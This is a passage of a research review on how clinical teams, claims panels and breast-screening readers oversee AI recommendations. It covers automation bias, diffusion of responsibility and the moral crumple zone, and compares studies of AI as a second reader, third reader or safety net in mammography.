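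In the better-performing half of the teams, a doubt followed directly after someone consulted the ventilator far more often than chance would predict (*z* = 5.09, where anything above 1.96 is significant). This was not so in the weaker teams (*z* = 0.87), and comparing the two values suggests a real difference. The equivalent result for new diagnoses (*z* = 3.01 against 1.55) is less convincing, because a gap that size could easily arise by chance. The better teams did not consult the ventilator more often than the others (about 16 times per 20 minutes, against 19) or voice significantly more doubts (5.7 against 4.7).

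After someone questioned a colleague, doubts were less common than chance would predict, in both better and weaker teams. Bienefeld and colleagues suggest that people find it easier to object when they can point to a machine's data instead of a colleague's word. Another possible explanation is that people tend to ask colleagues several questions in a row, so the next recorded event is often another question and not a doubt.

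The study also can't show that consulting the ventilator improved treatment, since more skilled teams may have been better at spotting trouble in its data. The results compare teams, not professions, so they leave open whether nurses challenged doctors as readily as doctors challenged nurses. Staff who spoke up were using the ventilator's data to question each other. The researchers planted no errors in that data, so they did not test how well staff could question the machine itself.

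### The missing trial

None of these studies measured how often a clinical team accepts wrong advice from an AI, whether discussion makes this more or less likely, or whether early advice stops specialists from sharing information that only they have. The studies also did not follow patients to see whether the advice helped them.

A trial could answer the first three questions with simulated tumour boards. Real specialists would each receive the part of the file they would normally have. Independent experts would decide the best treatment for each case beforehand, using all the facts. The researchers would randomly assign boards to work without an AI, to see its advice before the discussion, or to see it after a provisional decision. The boards without an AI would show how often specialists make the same mistakes unaided.

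Some of the AI's recommendations would be wrong, either because it lacked a fact that one specialist had or because it misread something that everyone could check. The AI would also report true facts that nobody else knew, attaching the original document half the time, to test whether proof can replace a colleague's confirmation. Specialists would vote privately before and after the discussion, and observers would record who mentioned each fact and who objected.

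Such a trial would need to be large. If boards accepted 60% of wrong recommendations when they saw them first and 40% when they saw them later, researchers would need about 94 independent decisions on wrong recommendations in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Decisions by the same board tend to be similar, which might raise that number to about 122. If each board faced four wrong recommendations, the trial would need 31 boards per group, or 93 across three groups. With four members per board, that is about 370 specialists.

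Researchers would need to study working hospitals to learn whether patients benefit, and it would be unethical to plant errors there. They could instead randomly choose the meetings at which a board sees the AI's advice after making its provisional decision. They would then need to follow the patients for several years, and hospitals would probably be using a newer model by then.

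## Assigning responsibility within the team

When a tumour board or a claims panel acts on a wrong recommendation, the question of who was responsible can mean several things. Suppose the AI recommends refusing a disability claim, and all three officials sign without opening the medical annex, where a specialist's letter shows that the claim is valid. People might be asking who caused the refusal, whose job it was to read the annex, who felt responsible for reading it, or who has to answer for the mistake, and the answers may differ.

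In *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023) take most of these distinctions from the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart. On their account, someone can be responsible for an event because they caused it, had a duty as part of their role, are liable to legal penalties, or deserve moral praise or blame. An AI can cause things and have tasks, but only people and institutions can have duties or deserve blame. How responsible someone feels is a separate matter, which psychologists measure with questionnaires.

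A person can be a cause of an outcome that would have happened without them. If the panel decides by majority and all three officials vote to refuse, each can truthfully say that the claim would have failed without their vote. This excuse fails under the test of causation that Porter and colleagues use, which counts an action as a cause if it is a necessary part of some set of conditions that is enough to produce the outcome. Any two votes are enough to refuse the claim, and each official's vote is a necessary part of such a pair, so all three officials caused the refusal.

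### Diffusion of responsibility

Diffusion of responsibility means feeling less responsible for an outcome because others share the task. The idea comes from research by the psychologists John Darley and Bibb Latané on why bystanders fail to help. In the best-known experiment (1968), students talking over an intercom heard another student apparently having a seizure. Before the seizure ended, 85% of those who thought nobody else could hear it went for help, compared with 31% of those who thought four others could hear it.

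Social loafing is a drop in effort, whether or not the person feels less responsible. *Social Agency as a continuum*, a review, treats loafing as one result of diffusion of responsibility, but either can occur without the other. An official may feel fully responsible for a claim and still skip the annex because a colleague has probably read it. Another may feel less responsible in a group but read just as carefully out of professional pride.

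Acting with others can make people feel less responsible, and this isn't only an excuse made up afterwards. In the experiment in *Losing Control in Social Situations*, people played a game in which they could lose points, sometimes with another player. They felt less in control of the result when the other player was there, however many points they lost. If they had been shifting blame to protect themselves, the effect should have been larger after big losses. According to the review *What is new with Artificial Intelligence?*, the presence of a robot can also weaken people's sense of control.

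### Leaving the job to the machine

After the first of Skitka's flight experiments, the 39 students who had flown with the automated aid rated how far it had allowed them to "off-load responsibility" for their monitoring tasks. Students who gave higher ratings tended to have made more omission errors (a correlation of 0.44) and more commission errors (0.66). Because the group was small, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.14 to 0.66 for omission errors and from 0.43 to 0.81 for commission errors.

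The students answered after the flights, so the correlations don't show that off-loading responsibility caused the errors. Someone who had stopped watching the gauges might simply have been describing that. Trust in the aid could also explain both. Students who believed that the aid made them more accurate made more errors, and those who thought it had given more wrong directives made fewer. (One sentence in Skitka's report has this the wrong way round, crediting the students who found the aid most reliable with the fewest errors, but the report's own correlations show the opposite.)

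The robot experiment that Robohub described shows more clearly what happens to people's attention. In *Lean back or lean in?* (2023), 42 students in Berlin searched 320 images of circuit boards for 96 defects, such as cracks, scratches and bad soldering. Each image stayed blurry until the student moved a small window over it with the mouse, so the researchers could record how much of every board the student looked at. Some students worked alone. The others received boards that a robot arm appeared to have inspected already, with red marks around the defects. The robot marked every defect on the first 240 boards and missed five on the last 80.

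Students who followed the robot found an average of 3.30 of those five defects, missing 34%, while students working alone found 4.23 of the same five, missing 15%. The evidence is modest because the difference is statistically significant only on a one-sided test, which looks for an effect only in the predicted direction.

The two groups did not differ significantly in how much of each board they uncovered, how long they searched or how responsible they said they felt. The researchers suspect that students with the robot looked at the boards without taking in what they saw. After 240 boards on which the robot missed nothing, these students had good reason to expect no misses, and people easily overlook what they don't expect. So this may not be loafing in the sense of lower motivation.

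The robot still improved the overall result. Students working alone found about 80% of the defects. The robot found 91 of the 96 and the student working with it found another 3.3 on average, for a total of about 98%, assuming that students left the robot's correct marks in place. If the students with the robot had been as attentive as those working alone, the total would have been 99%. An employer who looked only at the total would hardly notice this difference, although the students with the robot missed more than twice as many of its errors as they would have with that level of attention.

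### Telling people that the decision is theirs

One possible remedy when people leave a decision to the AI is to remind them that they are responsible for it. Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023) tried this in *Check the box!* with 93 people, most of them students, who each worked alone. Participants chose five of ten applicants for each of two jobs, using a dashboard that scored the applicants' suitability. For each job, the dashboard overrated two applicants and underrated one, and participants could discover these errors only by opening the more detailed pages.

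One group received only basic instructions. A second also read that EU data protection law required them to verify the dashboard's assessment, that they were responsible for the selection, and that they would have to answer questions about their reasoning. A third read instead that similar systems had made errors.

The reminder made people agree more strongly that they had checked because they felt responsible (3.50 on a five-point scale, up from 2.64), but their logged checking did not increase significantly. The warning about errors worked somewhat better. For the first job, people who received it opened an average of about 15 of the most detailed pages, compared with 8 for those given basic instructions and 10 for those given the reminder, although most other measures of checking did not increase significantly. Neither message led to better choices, but all groups averaged more than four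 correct applicants out of five, which left little room for improvement.

The rise in felt responsibility may not be real either. People answered a question about whether they had checked because they felt responsible under the data protection law, and only the group with the reminder had just read about that law. The experiment was also too small to rule out a useful effect on checking. On the first job, the reminder could plausibly have led people to open from four fewer to eight more detailed pages.

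### Accepting blame after a mistake

People seem to do the opposite when they assign blame. In *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026) asked 1,801 people to imagine that a bank employee processes loans with either an AI or a colleague, and that an investigation finds the pair responsible for a mistake. Nothing in the story indicates which of the two made it. Participants divided the responsibility on a slider, where 50 was an equal split and 100 put all of it on the employee. Sometimes they imagined being the employee, and sometimes they judged someone else.

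| Imagined mistake | Who the employee is | Share when paired with an AI | Share when paired with a colleague |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination (study 1) | The participant | 48 | 41 |
| Falsified client finances (study 2) | Someone else | 65 | 51 |
| Wrong file numbers (study 2) | Someone else | 65 | 54 |
| Loans that clients could not repay (study 3) | The participant | 59 | 48 |
| Discrimination (study 4) | The participant | 56 | 45 |
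| Discrimination (study 4) | Someone else | 64 | 55 |

In every comparison, the employee got a larger share of the responsibility when working alongside an AI. Nyilasy and colleagues attribute this to people seeing an AI as less free to choose what it does. In their second study, this perception accounted statistically for about 44% of the difference.

The slider may explain some of the rest. Participants could divide responsibility only between the two team members, so anyone who blamed the bank's managers or the AI's developer couldn't say so. Someone who thinks software can't deserve blame would have to assign all of it to the employee. With a colleague, an equal split is also the natural answer when nobody knows who made the mistake, and answers did cluster more tightly in the colleague condition. With an AI, people disagreed much more, so the averages don't represent a typical view.

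Other studies suggest that the effect depends on the situation. In *AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution*, people read about a legal decision in which the AI played a small, moderate or large part. They held the human less responsible as the AI's part grew (5.56, 4.44 and 3.87 on a seven-point scale). This is compatible with the loan studies, because the scenarios with more AI involvement also gave the human less authority. In both cases, people seem to assign responsibility to whoever they think was in control.

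Results were less stable when people made a real choice about money. In *Sharing responsibility with a machine*, Strobel and Kirchkamp (2017) had people decide jointly with another person or a machine how to divide money with someone else. They reported that the type of partner strongly affected how responsible people felt but had little effect on what they chose. A later version of the paper (Kirchkamp and Strobel, 2018) reported that the type of partner had no effect on how responsible or guilty people felt.

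Studies of imagined loans can show how people talk about blame, and perhaps how customers or colleagues would react to a real scandal, but they are poor evidence of how carefully anyone would check a loan. The participants had no file to read and nothing to lose, and they learned of the mistake before they thought about responsibility. A real loan officer decides how closely to read a file before knowing whether the AI is wrong. An officer could leave the checking to the AI and later sincerely accept most of the blame, so these studies don't contradict the flight experiment. Nyilasy and colleagues acknowledge that they measured stated opinions, not behaviour.

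### Making people answer for their decisions

People who expect to explain a decision have a reason to check it beforehand. Kupfer and colleagues cite a flight simulation in which people relied less blindly on automation when researchers made them responsible for their overall performance or accuracy. *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* describes a simulated combat task in which 52 students identified targets with an automated aid. Students whose aid was 60% reliable made more mistakes than those whose aid was 80% reliable, but this difference disappeared among students held accountable for their performance.

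The results for professional pilots were different. Mosier, Skitka and Heers had pilots fly simulated flights in which the automation sometimes failed, and told some of them that they would be accountable. Telling them this had no significant effect. However, pilots who said they felt accountable for how they used the automation were more likely to double-check it and made fewer errors, whatever the researchers had told them.

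This pattern doesn't show that making officials feel accountable would reduce errors. The researchers noticed it only after the experiment, and careful pilots may both check more and feel more accountable. But it may explain why accountability helped the students. Students normally answer to nobody for a simulated flight, so the researchers' instructions changed their situation. Professional pilots already answer to an airline and a regulator, so the prospect of explaining one more flight may add little. Claims officials could resemble either group, depending on whether anyone currently asks them about their decisions.

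Kupfer and colleagues cite earlier findings that accountability improves performance when people must justify how they decided, but not when they must justify only the result. If an official answers only for results, the safest course is to agree with a usually reliable AI, because a mistake is easier to excuse when the AI recommended it. Requiring the official to explain which documents supported the decision means that agreeing with the AI is not enough to justify it.

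Team members may also answer to different people. *Do the Right Thing* describes a simulated meeting in which managers from different departments discuss an advertisement. Managers who must justify themselves to their own departments may favour the department's preferred way of deciding, which can make agreement harder. A surgeon who answers to the head of surgery might likewise defend operating. Some of this disagreement could be useful in a team that oversees an AI, because wrong recommendations get through when the team agrees too easily, but a surgeon defending surgery is not necessarily looking for the AI's mistakes.

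Members can also hold each other to account. Rashid (2015) surveyed 45 teams in five organisations and found that teams whose members did this more performed better. The study didn't involve AI, and a survey can't establish whether the accountability or the better performance came first. It may be easier to ask a colleague for an explanation in a team that is already doing well.

### Many hands and the moral crumple zone

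The official who signs a wrongful refusal may be only one of dozens of people who contributed to it. For example, developers may have trained the AI on old decisions, a supplier sold it, a manager set the daily caseload, and someone else put a specialist's letter in an annex. This makes it hard to say who should answer for the decision, and often nobody does. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands.

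AI increases the number of people involved in a decision. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022) points out that different people may design, train, evaluate, deploy and monitor a model, and that they often build on general-purpose tools from companies that never see how others use them. A developer can say the model only makes recommendations, and an official can say the model was supposed to be accurate.

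People can also blame the operator closest to an accident, even if that person had little control over what happened. Madeleine Clare Elish calls this operator a moral crumple zone, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. By taking the blame when an automated system fails, the operator protects the technology and the companies behind it.

Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, shows how this can happen to a team. The autopilot disconnected after the aircraft's speed sensors iced over, and the crew then lost control. Elish argues that the main causes lay in how the pilots and the automation interacted, which no certification covers. Since the autopilot had not malfunctioned in any way that its certification recognised, the pilots were the only part of the system left to blame. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), which discusses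 her argument, gives a hospital example in which a chatbot recommends a medicine that is dangerous for the patient, and people blame the nurse whose job was to catch the mistake.

Taking the blame can also harm the operator. *Bad, mad, and cooked* (2022), on military teams that use AI, describes the moral injury of operators who take the blame for civilian deaths they could not have caused without the technology. Some of them may have fully understood what was happening and still felt like a small part of a larger system.

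People may accept this role too readily. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) had 274 people, each working alone, oversee a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies. The screen always showed six possible actions, but an AI could disable some as unsafe, so each person had six, four, two or one available. In the last emergency, every action led to a crash. People with one available action felt less responsible for the crash than the others, but those with two felt about as responsible as those with six.

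Faas and colleagues conclude that people feel responsible as long as they have a meaningful choice. In the experiment's last emergency, however, no available action could have saved the drone, so the choice between two actions only appeared meaningful. A designer could exploit this by adding a button that changes nothing, but Faas and colleagues say that such pseudo-choices should not count as oversight under the EU's AI Act. A designer might also want to remove choices altogether, because the people with only one available action made the best decisions.

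To avoid creating a crumple zone, an agency can check each duty before assigning it. Porter and colleagues propose that a duty be clear, suited to the context, achievable with the support available, and free of conflict with the person's other duties. "Make sure the AI is right" is too unclear to meet this standard. An official can't read a forty-page annex in 72 seconds, and a target of a hundred claims per meeting conflicts with reading annexes at all. An official who fails at such a duty has probably helped cause the wrongful refusal, but most of the blame belongs to whoever designed the job.

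### Dividing up the checks

The simplest arrangement is to give each check a named owner, so that one official is responsible for reading the medical annex and another for reading the work history. The owner can't assume that somebody else has done the check, but the panel loses its backup. Suppose an official who reads the annex notices the AI's mistake 60% of the time. An owner who reads it for 90% of claims catches 54% of such mistakes (0.9 × 0.6). If nobody owns it and each of the three officials reads it for half the claims, together they catch 66% (1 − 0.7³), provided that they act independently and one objection is enough.

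Shared responsibility can catch more mistakes than a named owner even when every official skips many of the annexes, though it takes 1.5 readings per claim instead of 0.9. A named owner does better only when each official would otherwise read the annex for fewer than about 38% of claims. In practice, the threshold is probably higher, because officials tend to skip the same long annexes and miss the same subtle mistakes. If a team names an owner, blind second readings of a random sample of claims would keep some of the backup that shared responsibility provides.

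With individual records, a team can give its members the kind of individual feedback that helped paired checkers in Berlin. A log of opened documents would not reveal inattention like that of the students beside the robot, but it still has some value, because people in the personnel experiment who opened more of the most detailed pages chose somewhat better applicants.

Explanations written after a decision can also be inaccurate. Mosier and colleagues found that pilots who described their decisions afterwards tended to remember signals that had not been there. Officials should therefore record what they find as they read. They should also record their caseload and the time available, because without these details the record may be used to blame an official who never had a chance to do the job.

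A rotating challenger is a devil's advocate role that team members take in turn, so that nobody becomes known as the difficult colleague. The case for this arrangement is mostly theoretical. If the AI is right nine times in ten, an honest challenger will usually find nothing wrong, so an agency that rewards objections will get weak objections. The other members may also leave the checking to the challenger, and the team would then lose the backup their own checks provide.

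Joint sign-off, where everyone approves the whole decision, does the least to ensure that anyone checks. Skitka's two-person crews, whose members shared responsibility for all the monitoring, did no better than people working alone. Joint sign-off does give every official a veto, and it prevents them from claiming afterwards that the decision was somebody else's. The agency can make it more useful by having each official sign a specific statement, such as that they have read the medical annex and found nothing that contradicts the recommendation. The official responsible for the annex would then have to read it or knowingly sign a false statement, and the panel could not close the claim until that official had signed.

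## Settling disagreements between human readers and AI in breast screening

A breast-screening programme, unlike most claims panels, can often find out within a few years whether it was right to reject an AI's advice. If a panel sends a woman home and doctors later find a tumour, researchers can check whether the AI had flagged her images. Screening programmes also have long-established rules for settling disagreements between the people who read the images, and several have now let an AI take part.

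### From two readings to one decision

In Norway, two radiologists separately read each mammogram (a set of breast X-rays) and score each breast from 1 (normal) to 5 (strong suspicion of cancer). If both give only 1s, the woman gets the all-clear. If either gives a 2 or more, they discuss whether to recall her for further tests, consulting a third radiologist if they can't agree. According to *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI*, about 72 of every 1,000 mammograms went to discussion in 2024. The radiologists recalled about 32 of these women, 6 of whom had cancer.

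A second reader helps to catch cancers. *Screen-detected and interval breast cancer after concordant and discordant interpretations* (Martiniussen, Sagstad and colleagues, 2022) reports on 487,118 Norwegian women. In 23% of the cancers that screening caught, one of the two radiologists had scored the mammogram normal. But the radiologists had also discussed and dismissed 117 of the 911 interval cancers, which come to light between one screening and the next, and 277 of the 2,016 cancers found at the next screening. Panels were therefore rejecting correct warnings before any AI was involved.

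Some British centres send only disagreements to arbitration, while others review every proposed recall, including those both readers recommend. In Germany, both readers and a head radiologist hold a consensus conference on any case that either reader finds suspicious.

AI can be used at several points in this process. As a second reader, it replaces one of the two people. As a third reader, it is added to the two people and can send the panel a case that both of them cleared. In triage, it sorts mammograms by risk so that staff can spend less time on the lowest-risk ones. As a safety net, it shows nothing until a radiologist calls a suspicious mammogram normal, and then it prompts another look.

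### Replacing the second reader

Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, tested the first of these with old mammograms from 50,000 women at two London centres, of whom 45,602 remained after exclusions. The researchers knew which of these women had received a cancer diagnosis within 39 months, and compared two ways of reading the same mammograms. The human arm used the original two readers' opinions. The AI arm kept the first reader's opinion and replaced the second with a Google AI's.

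Twenty-two experienced readers, working in changing pairs, then arbitrated 8,732 cases under their own centre's rules. Each pair looked at the images first, including any from the previous screening. In the AI arm, they then saw the first reader's opinion and the AI's marks together, and knew which was which. The AI drew boxes around suspicious areas but showed no confidence level.

After arbitration, the two arms were about equally accurate. The pairs recalled 49.2% of the women with cancer in the AI arm and 48.0% in the human arm. These figures look low because they include cancers not found until years later. Specificity, the share of women without cancer whom the pairs did not recall, was 96.8% in the AI arm and 96.5% in the human arm. The AI arm met the study's target of being no more than five percentage points worse on either measure.

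Replacing a human reader with AI halved the number of ordinary readings, but arbitrations rose by 53%, from 3,449 to 5,283. Most of the increase came from the centre that arbitrates only disagreements, where arbitrations more than doubled. Warren and colleagues estimate that this saved 40% of reading time overall, assuming that an arbitration takes five times as long as an ordinary reading, but their published counts seem to give a saving nearer 34% on the same assumption. Some of the work also moves from one reader to two people who have to be free at the same time.

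Arbitration removed most of the false alarms, but also most of the AI's advantage in flagging cancers that appeared later. In the table, the "before" figures count a woman as recalled if either the human reader or the AI recommended recalling her.

| | Human arm, before | Human arm, after | AI arm, before | AI arm, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specificity | 91.3% | 96.5% | 88.2% | 96.8% |
| Cancers found at the original screening | 100% | 92.6% | 99.1% | 92.3% |
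| Interval cancers | 15.4% | 5.9% | 32.4% | 8.8% |
| Next-round cancers | 12.8% | 5.5% | 34.0% | 8.1% |

Of the 371 women with interval or next-round cancers, the first reader or the AI flagged 124 in the AI arm, and readers flagged 51 in the human arm. After arbitration, 31 women remained flagged in the AI arm and 21 in the human arm, so the AI arm's advantage shrank from 73 women to 10. The other 247 women in the AI arm never reached arbitration because neither the first reader nor the AI had flagged them.

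The human arm also shows how much recall decisions depend on who is on the panel. The original radiologists had recalled all 352 women whose cancer was found at that screening. New pairs who saw the same images and the same two human opinions decided not to recall 26 of these women.

### The 93 cancers that the pairs overruled

In 93 cases, the AI recommended recalling a woman who had or later developed cancer, and the pair overruled it. The original screening had caught 13 of these cancers, 28 were interval cancers, and 52 appeared at the next round.

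Not all 93 were good advice. Specialists who took no part in the arbitration had marked the true site of the cancer, or the place where it later appeared, for 84 of the women:

| What the AI had marked | Women |
|---|---|
| The cancer and nothing else | 24 |
| The cancer and at least one other area | 20 |
| One of the woman's cancers but not another | 4 |
| Only the wrong place | 36 |

In 36 cases, the AI flagged a woman who was later found to have cancer but marked the wrong area of the image. A pair of readers who checked that area and saw healthy tissue had no reason to recall her. Some of the later cancers may not have been visible to anyone. In *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms*, radiologists re-examined the earlier images of 46 interval cancers, knowing the outcome, and still could not see 41% of the cancers.

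For the remaining 48 women, the AI had marked at least one real cancer. Warren and colleagues suggest several possible reasons why the pairs dismissed these warnings. The AI cannot compare a mammogram with the previous one, and about three quarters of the 93 women had earlier images, compared with about half of all the women in AI-arm arbitrations. If a spot had looked the same three years before, the pair may have assumed it was harmless. False marks may also have made readers trust the AI less. These women had an average of 1.27 false marks, compared with 0.52 for all women with cancer. In a later survey, 15 of 21 readers said they "somewhat trusted" the AI, the second-lowest of five options.

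The pairs also had to find these cancers among a great many false alarms. The AI flagged 3,124 women who stayed free of cancer, and the pairs correctly overruled it for 2,307 of them, or 74%. On the published percentages, it also flagged about 105 of the women with interval or next-round cancers, and the pairs overruled it for 80, or 76%. For cancers that the original screening had caught, they overruled it only about 4% of the time. (At the centre that arbitrates only disagreements, the pairs never saw the flags that the first reader agreed with.)

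So the pairs could easily tell the AI's false alarms from cancers that people had already found, but could barely tell them from cancers that people had missed. Overruling the AI's early warnings only made recalls less frequent.

Simply trusting the AI more would have been a poor remedy. If the pairs had accepted every flag, they would have recalled 93 more women who had or would develop cancer, but also 2,307 more healthy women, or about 25 for each of the 93. The AI had at least partly located the cancer in only 48 of those 93 women, and counting only them raises the ratio to about 48 to one. The AI arm actually recalled about four healthy women for every woman with cancer.

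The study's design limits how far its results apply to a working clinic. The pairs' decisions affected no patients, only one of the 22 readers had used AI before, and the readers did the work outside their normal hours. Several of the researchers work for Google, which also trained the readers and used 10,000 cases from each centre to help set the AI's threshold. Google may have an interest in playing down its product's failures, but the researchers report as their main disappointment that little of the AI's early detection remained after the pairs' decisions, and they attribute this partly to the AI.

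### A second reader who sees the first reader's marks

Pairs who distrust an AI might dismiss its findings because of their source. Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, tested this by hiding the source in some cases. Either a radiologist or an AI read each mammogram first and marked anything suspicious. The second reader, a radiologist, saw the marks from the start, could accept, delete or add to them, and made the final decision alone, without a panel. Four second readers each read the mammograms of all 220 women. A random half of their cases came with the AI's marks, and in a separately chosen random half they learned whether a person or the AI had made the marks.

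Decisions were less accurate when the AI read first (80.8%) than when a person did (85.0%), mainly because the AI raised more false alarms. But when the first readings were equally right or wrong, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high after the AI as after a person. Second readers seemed more willing to correct the AI than to correct another person.

The second readers may have been more sceptical of the AI, or its mistakes may have been easier to recognise. They removed 63% of its false marks on large calcium deposits, which are usually harmless, but only 21% of its false marks on benign lumps. Many of the AI's mistakes were of the kind that is easier to recognise. A fair test of scepticism would show readers the same false mark and vary only whether it was attributed to the AI or to a person.

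When second readers knew whether the first reader was an AI or a human, corrections rose from 13.6% to 19.1%. These appear to be percentages of all readings (60 and 84 out of 440), not of the first readers' errors. The paper's abstract attributes the increase to disclosing that the first reader was an AI, but the published figures combine AI and human first readers, so they show only that corrections rose when second readers knew the source.

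Second readers also dismissed 13 cancers that both the first reader and the AI had correctly marked. Readers caught 85.2% of cancers when the AI went first and 90.7% when a person did. Without the 13 dismissals, the first figure would have been about 92%, so the dismissals probably kept the AI-first readings from matching the others.

In six of the 13 cases, the second reader had not been told the source of the mark, so prejudice against AI can't easily explain the dismissals. A reader might have guessed the source from the number of false marks, but the near-even split suggests that the marks were unconvincing. The cancers were mostly small lumps or faint differences between the breasts, and some boxes may have been too large or too small to draw attention to them.

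Thirteen cases from four readers is a small number, and cancer was far more common in the sample than in ordinary screening. Of the 220 women, 85 had cancer, compared with fewer than one in a hundred in a real programme. Readers behave differently when cancer is common. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, radiologists working without AI flagged 59% of a set of mammograms in a study with many cancers, while radiologists had flagged 34% of the same mammograms in routine screening. Sossavi and colleagues argue that comparisons between AI and human first readers remain fair because both read the same sample, but the correction rates would probably be different in a clinic. The second readers also had no earlier mammograms to compare. One of the researchers works for Hera-MI, which makes the AI, and the team set the AI's threshold specifically for the study.

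### Showing the AI's findings after people have decided

*Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026) reports the GEMINI study, which followed 10,889 women at a screening service in Aberdeen. Two people read each woman's mammograms as usual, and a third settled disagreements, all without seeing the AI's results. If they decided not to recall a woman but the AI flagged her mammograms, two or three senior readers reviewed her case using the AI's marks.

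The senior readers reviewed 1,345 cases and recalled 55 women, of whom 11 had cancer. This added 10.4% to the 106 cancers found by routine reading. The ordinary arbitration panel had already decided not to recall four of the 11 women. Using AI this way therefore gave the service a second chance to correct the panel's decisions, which it wouldn't have if the AI only replaced one of the first two readers.

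The senior readers spent 30 seconds or less on 63% of the cases, and recalled fewer than 1% of those women. In just over half of all dismissals, their reason was that the earlier mammogram showed no notable change. De Vries and colleagues take the speed as a sign that experienced readers can critically assess an AI's opinion and override it. It could equally be a sign of hurried dismissal. Only follow-up can settle this, because nobody yet knows how many of the 1,290 dismissed women had a developing cancer. If the proportion is the same as among the interval and next-round cases in London, the number will be about 40. It may be lower, because Aberdeen's AI flagged a larger share of women.

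The study also reports that AI could cut the number of human readings by up to 31%, based on a simulation in which the AI replaces some second readers and one person does each extra review. If three people do each extra review, the reduction falls to 19%. The simulation can't show whether first readers would become less careful once they knew no colleague would read after them. Some of the researchers worked for the AI's makers, although they had no access to the workspace where the others did the analysis.

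Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues (2026), in *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, used a similar arrangement for 15,356 women at a German screening unit. Two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result. A case went to the consensus conference if either radiologist found it suspicious or the AI gave it the highest risk score. The conference could see the AI's output. Cases to discuss rose from 1,403 to 2,264, and cancers found rose from 105 to 115.

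Nine of the extra ten cancers were invasive but of a type that tends to grow slowly, so some might never have harmed the woman. The AI missed 13 cancers that people caught, including four of an aggressive type called triple-negative. A conference that had learned to defer to the AI might have missed those too.

In the largest of these studies, some readers saw the AI's output before they had looked at the images. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) covered 461,818 women at 12 German sites. Radiologists could choose, for each mammogram, whether to use viewing software with AI. If they used it, their worklist showed a "normal" tag beside the mammograms that the AI rated least suspicious. For those it rated most suspicious, they saw no AI output unless they judged the mammogram normal.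 An alert called the "safety net" then marked the suspicious area and prompted them to reconsider. The other radiologist reading the mammogram saw this output only if they had also chosen the AI software.

The safety-net alert appeared 2,233 times. Radiologists changed their minds in 1,077 of these cases, 541 of the women were recalled, and 204 had cancer. Eisemann and colleagues say these cancers would have been missed without the alert, but the second radiologist might have caught some of them. The researchers don't yet know what happened to the women in the 1,156 cases where the radiologist rejected the alert.

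The "normal" tag carries the opposite risk, that radiologists will overlook cancers. They spent a median of 16 seconds on tagged mammograms and 30 seconds on those with neither a tag nor an alert. Eisemann and colleagues acknowledge that the tag may reduce needless recalls through automation bias. Radiologists still found 20 cancers among the tagged mammograms, so at least some of them kept looking. It will also take years to learn how many cancers they overlooked because of the tag.

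Overall, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women in the group read with AI and 5.7 in the group read without it, with similar recall rates. The figures are adjusted because the radiologists' choices had made the groups unequal. Some used the AI software for mammograms tagged normal, then switched to their old software for the rest. The correction held up in several checks, but it is a weaker safeguard than assigning mammograms at random. Some of the researchers worked for Vara, which sells the software.

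| | The AI's role | Who saw its output, and when |
|---|---|---|
| Warren and colleagues | Second reader | The arbitrating pair, after viewing the images |
| Sossavi and colleagues | First reader | The second reader, from the start |
| de Vries and colleagues | Extra check | Senior reviewers, after the routine decision |
| Lehnen and colleagues | Third reader | The consensus conference, after both readings |
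| Eisemann and colleagues | Triage and safety net | Readers who chose it: "normal" tags before reading, alerts after a normal verdict |

Showing radiologists the AI's output early doesn't have to make screening worse. In MASAI, a randomised trial in Sweden, AI sorted mammograms into single or double reading and, according to Lund University, marked suspicious findings for the radiologists. ecancer reports that screening caught 81% of cancers in the AI group and 74% in the control group, with similar false-positive rates (1.5% and 1.4%). Over two years, there were 82 interval cancers among about 53,000 women in the AI group and 93 among a similar number in the control group, a difference that could be due to chance. MASAI tested AI-supported screening as a whole, so these results don't show how often radiologists were right or wrong to go against the AI.

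### Do panels hold the AI to a higher standard?

In another Swedish trial, ScreenTrustCAD, consensus panels recalled 14.2% of the women whom only one radiologist had flagged, but only 4.6% of those whom only the AI had flagged, according to AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?*. Yet 22% of the women recalled after an AI flag had cancer, compared with 3.4% of those recalled after a single radiologist's flag. That works out to about 10 cancers found per 1,000 women flagged only by the AI, and about 5 per 1,000 flagged only by one radiologist.

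Panels recalled few of the women whom only the AI had flagged, but those they did recall often had cancer. This pattern suggests that the panels may have demanded too much evidence before acting on the AI's flags. The researchers suspect that radiologists relied less on the AI than on a colleague, but they also note that the signs it flags may be less obvious. A panel that weighed the AI's flags fairly would produce the same figures if a few of those flags were clear cancers and a great many were clearly not cancer.

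The Aberdeen and German studies allow a rough check, because their panels differed in how readily they acted on AI flags that routine readers had not supported.

| | Share of AI flags recalled | Share of those recalled who had cancer | Cancers per 1,000 flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aberdeen | 4% | 20% | 8 |
| ScreenTrustCAD | 5% | 22% | 10 |
| German third reader | 17% | 7% | 12 |

The German panel recalled about four times the share of flagged women that the Aberdeen panel did, but found only slightly more cancers per flag. With ten or eleven cancers in each study, chance could easily explain that difference. The German panel recalled 14 healthy women for each extra cancer, compared with four in Aberdeen. The comparison is rough because the AI systems and their thresholds differed, but it gives little reason to think the stricter panels were dismissing many cancers that further tests would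 have found immediately.

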